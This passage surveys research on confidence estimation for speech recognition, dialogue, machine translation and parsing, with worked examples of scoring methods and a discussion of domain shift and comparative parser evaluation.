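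Speech researchers had worked on confidence for longer and often combined several clues. *Neural network based measures of confidence*, published by SRI researchers in 1997, describes a small neural network that takes a set of features for each recognized word and is trained to output 1 if the word is right and 0 if it is wrong. The researchers scored the network by adding the confidence of each correct word, subtracting the confidence of each wrong one, and dividing by the number of words.

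Suppose a recognizer gets 8 of 10 words right and gives all of them a confidence of 0.9. Its score is (7.2 − 1.8)/10 = 0.54. If the network lowers the confidence of the two wrong words to 0.2, the score rises to 0.68. A recognizer that gets only 5 words right, each with a confidence of 0.9, scores 0.45 even if it gives its 5 errors a confidence of zero. A recognizer that makes many errors therefore cannot get a high score, even if it flags them all.

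Dialogue systems need to know whether they have misunderstood a whole request. Carpenter, Jin and colleagues (2001), in *Is This Conversation on Track?*, combined features from the recognizer, the parser and the course of the dialogue. The parser presumably helps because a misrecognized request often makes no grammatical sense, so a failure to parse it is evidence of a recognition error. Palmer and Ostendorf (2001), in *Improved word confidence estimation using long range features*, used features of the whole document to improve their confidence estimates. The better estimates improved the recognition of names in transcripts, and the names then helped to refine the estimates.

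Even an unreliable test of confidence could be useful, as when Zeppenfeld and colleagues ignored suspect words during speaker adaptation.

Work on translation began later. Gandrabur and Foster (2003), in *Confidence Estimation for Translation Prediction*, trained neural networks to estimate whether a suggestion of up to four words correctly continued the translation a person was typing. The networks used the translation model's probabilities and features of the context. Ueffing and Ney report that this significantly improved the quality of the suggestions.

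In 2003 a team at a Johns Hopkins University summer workshop extended the idea to complete translations, using neural networks and a simpler probabilistic classifier. The team focused on sentences but also studied words. *Confidence estimation for machine translation* (Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2004) reports results on Chinese-to-English translations from a single 2003 evaluation, so the results cannot show whether the estimates would have remained reliable on a different kind of text. The team also had to propose several definitions of "correct", because a sentence has many acceptable translations and a word that differs from the reference may still be right.

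A trained confidence estimator can also suffer from domain shift. It learns from examples how often outputs with certain features are right, and that relationship may change in a new domain. When candidate outputs agree closely, the system might be right 95% of the time on news but 70% on medical text. This change in the rule linking features to the labels "right" and "wrong" cannot be detected from unlabelled text. Quirk (2004) complained that earlier, hand-trained measures of translation quality needed slow, repeated tuning for each domain. He found that a small set of translations judged by people was better for training an estimator than a large set labelled automatically. This makes retraining for a new domain more practical, but someone still has to judge some translations from that domain.

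### Predicting parser accuracy on new text

A developer who cannot identify individual errors may still want to estimate a parser's accuracy on a new collection. Zhang and Wang's regression needs no annotated target text once fitted, but they did not test its predictions on text that was not used to fit it. It fitted best for the English Resource Grammar, whose failures were already the easiest to see, and less well for the four trained parsers, for which predictions would have been more useful.

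Another method compares parsers with each other. A 2008 method by Ravi and colleagues for predicting a parser's accuracy used the output of an additional trained parser. *Automatic Prediction of the Performance of Every Parser* (2024) defines a comparative F-score, which requires no hand-checked trees. It is the average of a parser's F-scores when its output is scored against each of the other parsers' outputs as if they were correct. If parser A has an F-score of 90 against parser B and 80 against parser C, its comparative score is 85.

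Agreement between parsers is evidence of accuracy only if they make different mistakes. Two parsers trained on WSJ would probably both apply its conventions for noun phrases to biomedical text, so they would agree on analyses that the biomedical annotators would mark wrong. Comparing a trained parser with a hand-written grammar should be more informative, because they are less likely to share a mistake.

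Translation quality is still difficult to estimate automatically in a new domain, as *Toward domain-specific machine translation and quality estimation systems* (2026) describes.
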